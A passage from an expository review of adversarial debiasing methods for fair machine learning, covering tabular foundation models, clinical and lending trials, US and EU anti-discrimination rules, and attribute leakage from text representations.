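For a high earner with a predicted probability of 0.3, and with r = 0.6, b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the target is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.0 if the person is a woman and 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 if the person is a man. The next tree therefore tends to raise the woman's score more, which makes a high score weaker evidence that someone is a man. The adversary then retrains on the new scores, and the process repeats.

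Without a sex column in the table, the tree can make this distinction only through proxies such as occupation, so some men in mostly female occupations will benefit and some women in mostly male ones will not. The adversary here is still a model in training, so it can fall behind the classifier.

### What a foundation model gains and loses

Tabular foundation models have now overtaken trees in some comparisons. On the 120 census tasks, one of them, TabPFNv2.5, averaged 77.0% accuracy without any training on the task itself. FairTFM, the version with an adversary, learned from 300,000 artificial tables, each with 150 rows and six columns. During this pretraining, the encoder effectively minimises

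L_y − λL_s

where L_y is the loss on the outcome and L_s is the adversary's loss on whichever column the training program has marked as protected. The fairness weight λ is fixed throughout pretraining. A user who wants a different balance has to switch to another pretrained version, but doesn't have to train anything.

| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
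| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0% | 12.1 | 9.8 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 74.4% | 11.6 | 9.7 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 4.3 | 6.9 |

At λ = 0.7, FairTFM was as accurate as logistic regression and clearly fairer. It was about four points less accurate than TabPFNv2.5, but much of that gap probably comes from FairTFM's small size. Kenfack and colleagues also trained a model of the same basic design on the same kind of data without the fairness components. On ten tasks, that model was about as accurate as FairTFM at λ = 0.7, and less fair. A larger FairTFM might therefore come closer to TabPFNv2.5's accuracy, though nobody had tested this when the paper appeared.

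Raising the weight λ further, from 0.7 to 25, lowered accuracy by another 4.1 points and reduced the parity gap by only 1.8 points, although it reduced the equal opportunity gap by 4.0. For parity alone, λ = 25 looks like a poor choice. FairPFN, an earlier foundation model that targets a causal definition of fairness, was slightly more accurate than FairTFM and had a smaller parity gap, but it was worse at ranking people, with an AUC of 0.695 compared with 0.731. Kenfack and colleagues conclude that FairTFM dominates FairPFN, but this conclusion relies on versions saved earlier in pretraining, which a user would need validation data to select.

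FairTFM was also compared with trees and logistic regression trained separately for each task under an explicit fairness constraint. For income in Alabama with sex as the protected attribute, FairTFM matched or beat these models on equalized odds and equal opportunity. With age as the protected attribute, the constrained models did better on both measures. A lender with one fixed task and enough data might reasonably prefer to train its own constrained model, since FairTFM's advantage is greater for someone with many small tasks.

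### What the datasets can support

A method can show an improvement only if there is a stable gap to reduce. Han and colleagues checked for such a gap by training an ordinary network ten times on each dataset, with different splits.

| Dataset | Parity gap by sex (points) | Recommended for fairness tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 16.7 ± 0.7 | Yes |
| German | 7.4 ± 4.4 | No |
| Census income | 9.1 ± 0.3 | Yes |
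| Census travel time | 8.6 ± 0.5 | Yes |
| Census public health coverage | 2.1 ± 0.6 | No |
| Census employment | 0.6 ± 0.2 | No |
| Census mobility | 0.2 ± 0.2 | No |

On German, the gap by age was 12.2 ± 6.0 points, so a different random split could easily change it by more than the difference between two fairness methods. The gap by sex has a worse problem, since sex can't be recovered from the German table. Han and colleagues, like many earlier researchers, still divide the borrowers into 690 "men" and 310 "women". A smaller gap between these groups isn't evidence that a method treats women and men more equally. The results by age don't have this problem, but they still come from only 1,000 people.

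*Retiring Adult* (2021), by Ding, Hardt and colleagues, proposed the census tasks as replacements for the Adult dataset. The tasks use data from the American Community Survey, which is much larger and more recent than Adult. The income task keeps Adult's $50,000 cut-off and covers people over 16 who worked at least an hour a week and earned at least $100. The other tasks are to predict whether someone has a job, has public health insurance, lived at the same address a year earlier, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. Researchers can test a method on each state separately, and the gaps between groups vary from state to state.

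FairTFM averages its results over 120 tasks, but 48 of them may have only small parity gaps. These are the coverage, employment and mobility tasks with sex or race as the protected attribute, where the gaps in Han and colleagues' data were all about 2 points or less. The two studies use somewhat different states and groups, so the gaps may be larger in FairTFM's tasks. A method can't gain much on a task with almost no gap, so results for the income and travel-time tasks alone would be more informative than the overall average.

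Comparing methods at the same level of fairness is difficult even with a good set of tables. One method may have 84% accuracy with a gap of 5 points and another 82% with a gap of 2, and neither is clearly better. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of 10 methods on six tables, notes that getting results at every chosen level of fairness requires trying many fairness weights. An adversary whose gap varies by several points between runs at the same weight also requires many runs at each weight.

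## Trials on hospital and lender records

Researchers compare methods on public datasets such as Adult, but nobody uses these datasets to make decisions. A hospital that adopts a model will use it on new patients, possibly in a different city from the patients it was trained on. The law may stop a lender from asking for the sensitive attribute that the adversary needs. Some trials have instead used records from institutions, including English hospitals and a Chinese online lender.

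### COVID-19 screening in four hospital groups

Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, trained a network to predict from six vital signs and 20 routine blood results whether a patient arriving at an emergency department had COVID-19. The protected attribute was ethnicity, which was not an input. The records had seven ethnicity categories, including "not stated".

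All the training data came from Oxford. It covered 114,957 patients from before the pandemic, who could not have had the disease, and 701 who tested positive in the first wave. The researchers matched each positive case to 20 uninfected patients by age. They then tested the model on 72,223 other patients, from Oxford's second wave and from hospitals in Portsmouth, Birmingham and Bedfordshire.

The adversary resembles the one Zhang and colleagues used for equalized odds. It receives the classifier's score and the true outcome, and guesses the ethnic category. Writing L_y for the classifier's loss and L_s for the adversary's, the classifier minimises

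L_y + L_y/L_s − αL_s

The middle term is new. Yang and colleagues added it to steer the classifier in the right direction early in training, assuming the adversary starts out accurate. If L_y is 0.5 and L_s is 0.2, the term is 2.5, and the classifier can shrink it quickly by making the adversary less accurate. But an untrained adversary that gives all seven categories the same probability has a loss of about 1.95, which makes the term only 0.26 with L_y still at 0.5. The term may therefore have little effect at the start unless the adversary is trained first.

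Yang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the seven groups' true positive rates and, separately, of their false positive rates, because a single difference in error rates can compare only two groups. Both standard deviations are zero under equalized odds. The table gives them in percentage points, without and with the adversary.

| Hospital group | Patients | COVID-19 cases | Spread of true positive rates | Spread of false positive rates |
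|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, second wave | 22,857 | 2,012 | 3.87 → 2.24 | 5.74 → 5.39 |
| Portsmouth | 37,896 | 2,005 | 4.90 → 4.80 | 3.61 → 3.61 |
| Birmingham | 10,293 | 439 | 9.85 → 9.75 | 5.10 → 3.87 |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 | 144 | 9.64 → 9.54 | 10.39 → 9.70 |

The adversary reduced the spread of true positive rates by about 40% at Oxford, but by only 0.1 percentage points at each of the other three sites. Even these small reductions may be overstated, because the researchers seem to have rounded the variances to four decimals before taking square roots. Every value in the table is the square root of a four-decimal number (2.24% is √0.0005, for example). At Portsmouth the rounded variances are 0.0024 and 0.0023, so the true difference could be close to zero. The clearest improvement outside Oxford is in Birmingham's false positive rates.

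Overall performance hardly changed. With cut-offs intended to detect 90% of cases, both models detected between 84% and 87% at every hospital group in the test, and they never differed by more than 2.1 points. The share of uninfected patients they correctly cleared varied more, and the two models differed by 4.5 points at Portsmouth.

The spread counts each ethnic category equally, however few patients it contains. Bedfordshire's test data include 36 Black patients, of whom about four would have had COVID-19 at the overall rate there. Detecting one more of those four would raise the group's true positive rate by 25 points. Yata, Jena and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, which used a public table of 768 women. Their main test set had nine people over 50 with diabetes. The adversarial model detected seven of them and logistic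 regression detected five, so the rise of 22 points came from two patients. Over five random splits, the average gap in true positive rates between age groups fell from 33 to 30 points, with a standard deviation of more than 27.

Yang and colleagues also trained a model with the hospital group as the protected attribute, because equipment and record-keeping vary between hospitals. The true positive rate was 87.6% without the adversary and 87.8% with it. The spread of true positive rates across the four groups fell from 2.00 to 1.73 points, which is again the smallest change that the rounded variance can show. The spread of false positive rates fell from 5.29 to 4.80 points. All four groups had contributed training data, so this experiment doesn't test whether the model would be fair to a new hospital.

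### Heart failure and lung scans

The more recent *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 6,207 heart-failure patients at University of Florida Health to predict readmission or death within six months. It did not include an outside hospital. In the more common type of heart failure, the model missed these outcomes among Hispanic patients at 1.22 times the rate for White patients. Adversarial debiasing lowered this ratio to 0.99.

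That ratio doesn't show whether the model caught more Hispanic patients or missed more White ones. The researchers tried three mitigation methods and highlight a different one for each disparity, which favours lucky results. The original ratio was already within the 0.80 to 1.25 range they treat as acceptable. The original model was also weak, with an AUC of about 0.64.

In *Towards Fair Medical AI*, Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) used lung scans from a public screening trial. An existing model had turned each scan into 1,408 numbers, and they trained an encoder to rewrite these numbers while an adversary predicted the patient's sex and age from the result. After the rewriting, a new linear attacker's accuracy on sex fell from 99.4% to 64.7%, and its AUC from 0.999 to 0.669. The average error in predicting age rose from 2.7 to 4.2 years. The abstract describes this information as "no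 longer encoded", but an AUC of 0.669 shows that some information about sex remained, and a non-linear attacker might find more.

The most interesting test imitated sabotage by reversing the cancer labels of male patients in the training data and leaving the women's alone. With all the men's labels reversed, a classifier using the original numbers had a gap of nearly 100 percentage points between the sexes' true positive rates, presumably because it could identify the men and learn a separate rule for them. With the rewritten numbers, the gap never exceeded 4.6 points. So removing information about sex, even incompletely, can make it much harder for a later classifier to treat the sexes differently.

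### A critic for loan records

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, used data from PPDai, which they describe as China's largest platform for small unsecured loans. Two of the six authors worked there. The data cover 205,835 users, of whom 21% were women and 10% were more than 90 days late in repaying. The 37 columns include education and phone use, such as the number and length of calls. Gender was the protected attribute.

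Their adversary is a critic, which doesn't guess anyone's gender. It assigns a number to each representation h and tries to make the average for women as different as possible from the average for men. A limit on the critic's slope stops it from simply multiplying its outputs. The largest difference that any such critic could achieve, with a slope of at most 1, is the Wasserstein distance, D. This is also the least average movement needed to turn one group's distribution of h into the other's. The encoder and decoder minimise

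reconstruction error + αD

The outcome plays no part in this training. A separate logistic regression later predicts default from h. If that classifier's score changes by at most K for each unit of movement in h, then

difference in average scores ≤ K × D

With D = 0.02 and K = 5, for example, the groups' average scores differ by at most 0.10. This limit doesn't apply to yes-or-no decisions. If h is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man, D is still 0.02, but a cut-off at 0.50 separates the women from the men perfectly.

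Another weakness of the experiments is that the critic was linear, so it could detect only a difference between the groups' averages. Louizos and colleagues raised the same objection to the prototype method.

On the loan data, the learned representation was no fairer than deleting the gender column. Feng and colleagues conclude that gender matters little for predicting default in this table. They plot the prediction scores without giving the values, and describe their method as less accurate than the unconstrained methods but more accurate than the prototype method. The learned representation also lost more of the information in each record, with a reconstruction error of 0.21 compared with 0.09 for an ordinary autoencoder trained without the gender column. If PPDai only wanted to predict default, it had no good reason to prefer the adversarial version.

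On Adult, deleting the sex column reduced the gap between men's and women's scores but did not remove it. Men's average predicted score for a high income was 2.39 times women's with the column and 1.95 times without it. Feng and colleagues suggest using their method to check whether deletion is adequate for a given dataset, which seems sensible.

On credit data from Taiwan, Parikh and colleagues used fair normalizing flows to match the groups' overall distributions. The parity gap fell from 7 points to 1, but the equalized odds gap rose from 0.08 to 0.14 and AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.68. A lender would also have to decide whether to match the groups overall, as here, or only among people with the same outcome, as in the COVID-19 trial.

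### Access to the protected attribute

The COVID-19 model needs ethnicity only during training. It then makes predictions from blood results and vital signs, so a hospital can use it for patients whose ethnicity was not recorded. The encoders of Xie and colleagues and of LAFTR, and FairBayes's separate cut-offs, need the attribute for every new person, so missing entries are a serious problem for these methods. In the COVID-19 data, ethnicity was "not stated" for 12% of Oxford's pre-pandemic patients and 22% of Portsmouth's.

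In US lending, the main rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes to implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lenders may not ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex except in certain circumstances (CFPB, 2017). The main exception is mortgages, where lenders covered by the mortgage disclosure law must generally collect race, ethnicity and sex, according to CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5*. A mortgage lender may therefore have the data it needs to train an adversary, while a credit card company usually has to do without the attribute or estimate it from other information, such as names and addresses.

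A lender that has the data may still not be allowed to use it in a decision. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) bars lenders from considering race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless the law permits or requires it. An encoder that takes an applicant's sex as input would be hard to reconcile with that rule. The wording doesn't settle whether a lender may use such data in training. A lender could argue that using an adversary on past loans doesn't involve considering a new applicant's sex, and an opponent could reply that building the scoring model is part of the transaction. The rules on age are looser, and CFPB guidance stated in January 2026 that a scoring system may favour applicants aged 62 or older.

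A rule change in 2026 removed one legal reason to use the method. Under the older "effects test", a neutral lending practice could be unlawful if it harmed one group more than others and a less discriminatory alternative would have served the lender's purpose. An adversarially trained model of similar accuracy might have been such an alternative. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) says the new rule effectively ends this kind of liability under the Act. The rule took effect on July 21, and CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. According to Orrick (2026), neutral criteria now break the law only if they work as proxies and the lender applies them with discriminatory intent.

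Lenders may still have reason to watch for unintended gaps. The rule interprets only the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, not other discrimination laws, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes it as unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading. The rule also narrows special purpose credit programs, in which lenders could openly consider some protected traits.

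In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation bars organisations from processing data on ethnic origin or health unless an exception applies. This restriction does not cover sex or age. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring. They may process the restricted data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data would suffice, and they must delete it once the bias is corrected. An adversary that uses ethnicity only during training fits these conditions much better than an encoder that requires it for every applicant.

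These trials provide little evidence about what a developer loses by keeping the attribute out of the encoder. Feng and colleagues compared ordinary models with and without gender as an input, but did not make the same comparison for their fair encoder. In the COVID-19 trial, neither model received ethnicity as an input, so the gains came from training alone. The improvement at Oxford suggests that using the attribute only in training can work, at least for patients similar to those in the training data.

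### No documented live use

None of these papers documents a hospital or lender using an adversarially trained model for live decisions. Yang and colleagues call their second-wave Oxford test "prospective" because the patients came after the training period, but they ran the model on stored records. An earlier COVID-19 model that they use as a benchmark did reach a pilot deployment, but it used boosted trees, not an adversarial network. Yeh and colleagues want their model tested at other hospitals before any clinical use. Feng and colleagues had access to a working lender's data and staff, but they report only experiments on past loans.

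## First attempts on text, and what leaked

Lenders and hospitals hold letters, notes and messages as well as tables, and people's writing reveals a lot about their age, sex and background. A neural network also turns text into a representation h, so researchers could attach an adversary to h in much the same way. The early results on translation and word analogies looked promising, but neither included a test with a newly trained attacker.

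### Translating without the source language

Xie and colleagues tried their three-network method on translation into English, with the source language, French or German, as s. They trained on 198,435 French-English sentence pairs and 188,661 German-English pairs. Each source language had its own encoder, and both encoders fed one decoder, which produced the English. The adversary predicted from h whether the original was French or German.

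The table gives BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| System | From French | From German |
|---|---|---|
| A separate system for each language | 35.2 | 27.3 |
| One encoder for both languages | 35.5 | 27.7 |
| Two encoders and an adversary | 36.1 | 28.1 |
| Two encoders, no adversary | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| One encoder and an adversary | 35.4 | 27.7 |

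Hiding s improved the main task here. This fits the "win-win" case in the theory, because a good English translation shouldn't depend on the source language. Two encoders without an adversary did no better than one, so the extra encoder alone doesn't explain the gain. But the gain over the one-encoder system is only 0.6 points when translating from French and 0.4 from German, and the paper gives one score per system with no measure of spread.

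In this system, h is a sequence of lists, one per word or word fragment. The adversary that worked was a recurrent network, which reads a sequence item by item and keeps a running summary. Simpler feedforward adversaries failed, even with a mechanism for picking out the relevant positions.

Better translations don't show that the source language has been removed from h, and Xie and colleagues didn't train an attacker to check. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) point out in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* that several earlier papers on text had the same gap. Those papers mostly aimed at higher accuracy in a new language or domain, so it mattered less what an attacker could still recover.

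### Gender in word analogies

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. To complete "man is to woman as he is to …", a program calculates woman + he − man and looks for the nearest word, which should be "she". The same arithmetic reproduces stereotypes. For "he is to she as doctor is to …", the embeddings that Zhang and colleagues used gave "nurse", followed by "nanny".

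Zhang and colleagues took ten pairs of male and female words and calculated the main direction in which the members of a pair differ, g. Their model then changes v by

ŷ = v − (w · v) w

If w has length 1, this removes the part of v along w. The model only has to learn the direction w. The adversary receives ŷ and predicts how far the correct answer lies along g, so the model should learn a w close to g.

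Without the adversary, w ended up nearly perpendicular to g (w · g = 0.08). With it, w · g was 0.55, which is a strong match because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. But the removal is far from complete. If g has length 1, a vector pointing exactly along g would keep 1 − 0.55², or about 70%, of its gender component.

After training, the completions for "doctor" were "nurse", "obstetrician", "pediatrician", "dentist" and "surgeon". "Nanny" and "maid" were no longer on the list. "Nurse" stayed first, which Zhang and colleagues explain by saying it is the nearest word to "doctor" in these embeddings anyway. They print only this one list and don't count how many biased analogies remained.

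Removing a single direction may also miss most of the problem. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined word embeddings after an earlier method had removed the gender direction exactly from every word that isn't gendered by definition. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender associations and used a standard algorithm to sort them into two clusters. The clusters still matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, down from 99.9% before the removal. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original association of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

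Gonen and Goldberg expected Zhang and colleagues' method to do no better, but didn't test it. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, ran the clustering test on an adapted version that retrained the embeddings against the adversary. The clusters matched for 99.4% of words at first, 88.9% after the gender direction was removed and 66% after adversarial training, where 50% would mean no match. This suggests that the adversary can do more than delete a direction. However, Kenna trained only on Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, which supplied 1,312 words, and the paper doesn't test whether the altered embeddings still captured the words' meanings.

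### The test on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg wanted to test decisions about credit or hiring but found no suitable public data, so they used tweets. One task was to predict a tweet's sentiment, which they labelled as positive or negative from its emojis before deleting them. The other was to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user, after they deleted the user names. Neither task is inherently connected with race, gender or age.

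The race labels came from a collection of 59.2 million tweets, whose makers had inferred each label from the author's location and the words in the tweet. The labels distinguish African-American English from Standard American English, and Elazar and Goldberg use them as proxies for Black and white authors. Other researchers had assigned the gender and age labels by examining the LinkedIn profiles of 436 Twitter users by hand. The two age groups were 18–34 and 35 or over.

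The encoder was a recurrent network that read a tweet word by word and output its final state, a list of 300 numbers, as h. The classifier and the adversary each had one hidden layer, and a gradient reversal layer connected the adversary to the encoder. After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets.

They balanced the data so that every combination of outcome and group was equally common. This made base rates equal across groups and meant that guessing was right 50% of the time. This is the "win-win" case again, in which adversarial training should be most likely to work.

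| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Adversary's distance from 50% | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 1.0 points | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 3.9 points | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.5 points | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.4 points | 74.7% → 72.5% |

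Adversarial training achieved least for gender and age, even though those encoders appear to leak the least when judged by the adversary alone. It removed about 59% of the attacker's lead over guessing for race with sentiment, but only 16% for gender and 22% for age. Each test used 10,000 tweets, so sampling error is about half a percentage point, too small to explain any of the attackers' scores.

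To check whether the encoder had at least hidden race in the tweets it trained on, Elazar and Goldberg trained new attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The attackers' accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3% across the four cases, so the encoder hadn't fully hidden race even there. For race with sentiment, they also tried 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. The attacker classified 59.7% of them correctly, more than in the original test.

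With balanced data, a representation without leakage guarantees demographic parity. The paper's appendix claims that it also guarantees equalized odds and equal opportunity, but that doesn't follow. Suppose a classifier predicts positive for 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones in one group, and for 60% and 40% in the other. With balanced data, it predicts positive for half of each group's tweets, so the prediction reveals nothing about the group, but the true positive rates differ by 20 percentage points.

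### When the outcome and the group go together

Real data are rarely balanced. Elazar and Goldberg give the example of CVs in which women are under-represented among those labelled fit for management. To imitate this imbalance, they drew 80% of the positive tweets from one group and 80% of the negative tweets from the other.

Race can now help a classifier predict sentiment, since knowing only the group of a tweet's author is enough to predict it with 80% accuracy. A network trained directly to recognise race from these tweets was right 83.9% of the time. If its mistakes are unrelated to sentiment, guessing sentiment from its predictions alone would be right about 70% of the time (0.839 × 0.8 + 0.161 × 0.2), which is better than the 67.4% that the ordinary classifier reached on balanced tweets.

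In this setting, the attacker could predict race from the sentiment encoded in h, so Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested it on balanced tweets, where sentiment does not help predict race. It still predicted race correctly 73.5% of the time without adversarial training and 60.6% with it. With adversarial training, sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 76.8%.

### Bigger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

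Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by giving it up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, changing its weight, and training up to ten adversaries at once from different random starting points. This table shows the attacker's accuracy on the balanced data at the best setting for each change.

| Training | Race, with sentiment | Gender, with mentions | Age, with mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
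| No adversary | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| One adversary, 300 units, weight 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger adversary | 56.2% (5,000 units) | 55.4% (8,000 units) | 54.3% (500 units) |
| Different weight | 56.8% (weight 0.5) | 54.9% (weight 1.5) | 53.2% (weight 5) |
| Several adversaries | 54.8% (five) | 54.1% (five) | 55.7% (five) |

These results are the best of several tries, so every method looks better than a developer could expect from a new run. For age, the attacker scored 54.3% against an encoder trained with a 500-unit adversary but 60.2% against one trained with a 5,000-unit adversary, which is higher than with no adversary. The adversary's size had no consistent effect, and much of this variation may be chance.

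Using five adversaries instead of one helped in all three cases but lowered task accuracy by 0.9 to 2.4 points. It also made training less stable: sentiment accuracy stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data. With ten adversaries, the classifier never learned the task. A weight of 5 had the same effect on sentiment. Restarting the adversary at intervals, giving it a head start, adding layers and combining the successful changes brought no further improvement.

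On the unbalanced tweets, using five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy from 60.6% to 58.6%, but sentiment accuracy fell to 71.5%. Every other change increased the leakage. The attacker's accuracy rose to 70.8% with two adversaries and 67.9% with three.

### Why text is harder than a table

A tweet contains many weak clues to its author's group, and removing most of them may not hide it. Adult, the income dataset, has 14 columns, whereas a tweet can contain any of thousands of words, in any order and with many spellings. Suppose a tweet has 101 independent clues, each of which points to the right group 55% of the time. The majority of the clues will be right about 84% of the time. If adversarial training removes three-quarters of them, the majority of the remaining 25 will still be right about 69% of the time.

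In a table, an encoder can correct a clue directly, for example by subtracting five from every man's weekly hours. Dialect has no such simple correction, because it affects spelling, vocabulary and grammar together. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment ten times. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 tweets, and they were right about 776 of them, or 82%. One was "Going over Bae house", which leaves out the possessive ending. Attackers with an average accuracy of 56% can therefore be much more reliable about some people.

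Rare words are another difficulty because the network adjusts a word's embedding only when the word appears in training. A rare word used mainly by one group may therefore keep its association with that group. Words from the consistently recognised tweets were indeed rarer than words from tweets on which the attackers split evenly.

Most of the leakage came from the way the network combined words, however. Elazar and Goldberg showed this by exchanging parts between an ordinary encoder and one trained against five adversaries:

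| | Ordinary word embeddings | Embeddings from adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent layer | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Recurrent layer from adversarial training | 59.3% | 54.8% |

Replacing the recurrent layer lowered the attacker's accuracy on race by 5 to 13 percentage points, while replacing only the embeddings raised it.

Large pretrained encoders can also leak protected attributes. DeepMoji was trained on more than a billion tweets to predict emojis, without any labels for race. An attacker still recovered race from its representation with 84.7% accuracy, slightly better than Elazar and Goldberg's own network achieved when they trained it to predict race.

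Leakage is also likely to be worse when h has to preserve the text itself, because it is hard to keep a detail such as "the soup was cold" without revealing the customer's opinion. Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, studied a system that rewrites reviews, for example from negative to positive. Its encoder is supposed to keep the content and drop the sentiment, which the decoder receives separately. With a weight of 1, the adversary's accuracy fell to 52.8%, but a new classifier of the same design recovered the sentiment with 86.1% accuracy. Raising the weight to 10 lowered this only to 85.2%.

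Finally, tweets and letters rarely come with a record of the writer's race or age. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, a 2025 paper, notes that needing such labels for training limits the practical use of adversarial methods. Labels inferred from the words, like the race labels here, define the attribute partly by the same clues the encoder has to hide.

### Does the leakage carry over to new writers?

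An attacker can succeed on one collection of tweets by learning clues peculiar to that collection. The phrase "as a mother" is a clue to gender almost anywhere, but a word such as "bling" may suggest one age group in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films. Some clues are pure coincidence. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar himself, examined whether Elazar and Goldberg's attackers had found general clues or ones peculiar to their data.

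They repeated the gender and age experiments, but not the race ones, with the mention task. They then tested the attackers on held-out authors from the same collection and on other collections. Each cell gives the attacker's accuracy without and with adversarial training.

| Test text | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new authors | 56.8% → 53.7% | 67.9% → 53.5% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | 50.9% → 52.6% | – |
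| Another collection of tweets | 51.6% → 50.7% | – |
| Blogs | 50.9% → 50.0% | 50.6% → 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% → 49.3% | 51.0% → 50.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% → 48.3% | 50.3% → 50.2% |

The attackers' accuracy dropped close to chance on most of the new collections, even for the encoder trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had relied on patterns specific to one sample, which wouldn't bias a classifier's decisions about other people. They also showed 28 volunteers the ten tweets for which the attackers had predicted the writer's gender most confidently, and the volunteers couldn't tell the men's tweets from the women's.

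This is a good reason to doubt that the gender and age leakage matters much in practice, but it could still matter. The attackers beat chance on new authors from the same collection. The 52.6% for the 100 other authors comes from 49,600 tweets and would be more than ten standard errors above 50% if the tweets were independent. They aren't, because each author wrote hundreds of them, so the result is uncertain rather than negligible. A hostile user with labelled tweets from the new population could also train a new attacker on them, which Barrett and colleagues didn't try.

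The race result is harder to dismiss, because the attacker reached 59.7% on 166,000 unseen tweets and the dialect features it seems to have used are common well beyond one sample. But those tweets came from the same collection, with labels inferred in the same way, so the result doesn't show that the attacker would work on text from elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues describe their findings as "orthogonal" to the 2018 paper's main point, that adversarial training doesn't always remove bias.

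### Adversaries that have to differ

Training several adversaries helps only if they find different clues. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, a different team from the one behind the FFB benchmark, found that adversaries with different random starting points tend to learn much the same thing. They added a penalty on overlap between the adversaries' hidden layers:

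λ_diff × sum over pairs of adversaries of ‖HᵢᵀHⱼ‖²

Here Hᵢ holds the hidden-layer outputs of adversary i, with one row per tweet, and the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. Suppose two adversaries have one hidden unit each. If both units output (1, 1, −1, −1) on four tweets, their product is 4 and the penalty is 16. If the second outputs (1, −1, 1, −1) instead, the product and the penalty are both 0. The encoder then has to defeat adversaries that respond to different features of h.

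They tested this on sentiment and race with the same kind of imbalance as before. Two of the four combinations of sentiment and race each made up 40% of the training tweets, and the other two each made up 10%. The test tweets were balanced. The encoder was a frozen DeepMoji model followed by two trainable layers. The attacker was linear, and the results are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in true negative rates | Attacker on h | Attacker on the output |
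|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

The diverse adversaries gave the smallest gaps, and the standard deviation of the gap in true positive rates fell from 3.8 points with one adversary to 1.8 with diverse ones. Accuracy also rose, because the link between race and sentiment in the training tweets was misleading on the balanced test set. But most of the improvement came from having any adversary at all. The equalized odds gap, measured as the sum of the two gaps, fell from 0.80 without an adversary to 0.42 with one and 0.33 with three diverse ones, which is still large.

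The predictions became much fairer, but the attacker could still read race from the representation h almost as easily as before. Han and colleagues conclude that none of the methods offers meaningful privacy, and suggest that the pre-trained encoder itself has to be trained against the adversary.

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, did this with BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model. They report that newly trained attackers did little better than guessing on eight datasets, including both collections of tweets. Their encoder learns to make the adversary uncertain, much like MaxEnt-ARL. MaxEnt-ARL's near-perfect result on Adult collapsed once attackers rescaled h, so it would be worth testing this encoder with rescaled h too.

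In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) tested whether the classifier still relied on the attribute, since information can be present in h without affecting the predictions. They measured accuracy on tweets that go against the usual link between group and outcome, and compared it with the accuracy of a classifier trained on only one group, which can't exploit the link. If the two accuracies are 60% and 80%, for example, the reliance score is 1 − 60/80, or 0.25. A score of 0 means no sign of reliance.

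With RoBERTa, another pre-trained language model, adversarial training did not significantly reduce this score on either collection of tweets, even at the most effective weight tried. This conflicts with the smaller gaps Han and colleagues found on the race tweets. The encoders and measures differ, so it's unclear which result a developer with a new model should expect.

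## Removing protected attributes from language-model representations

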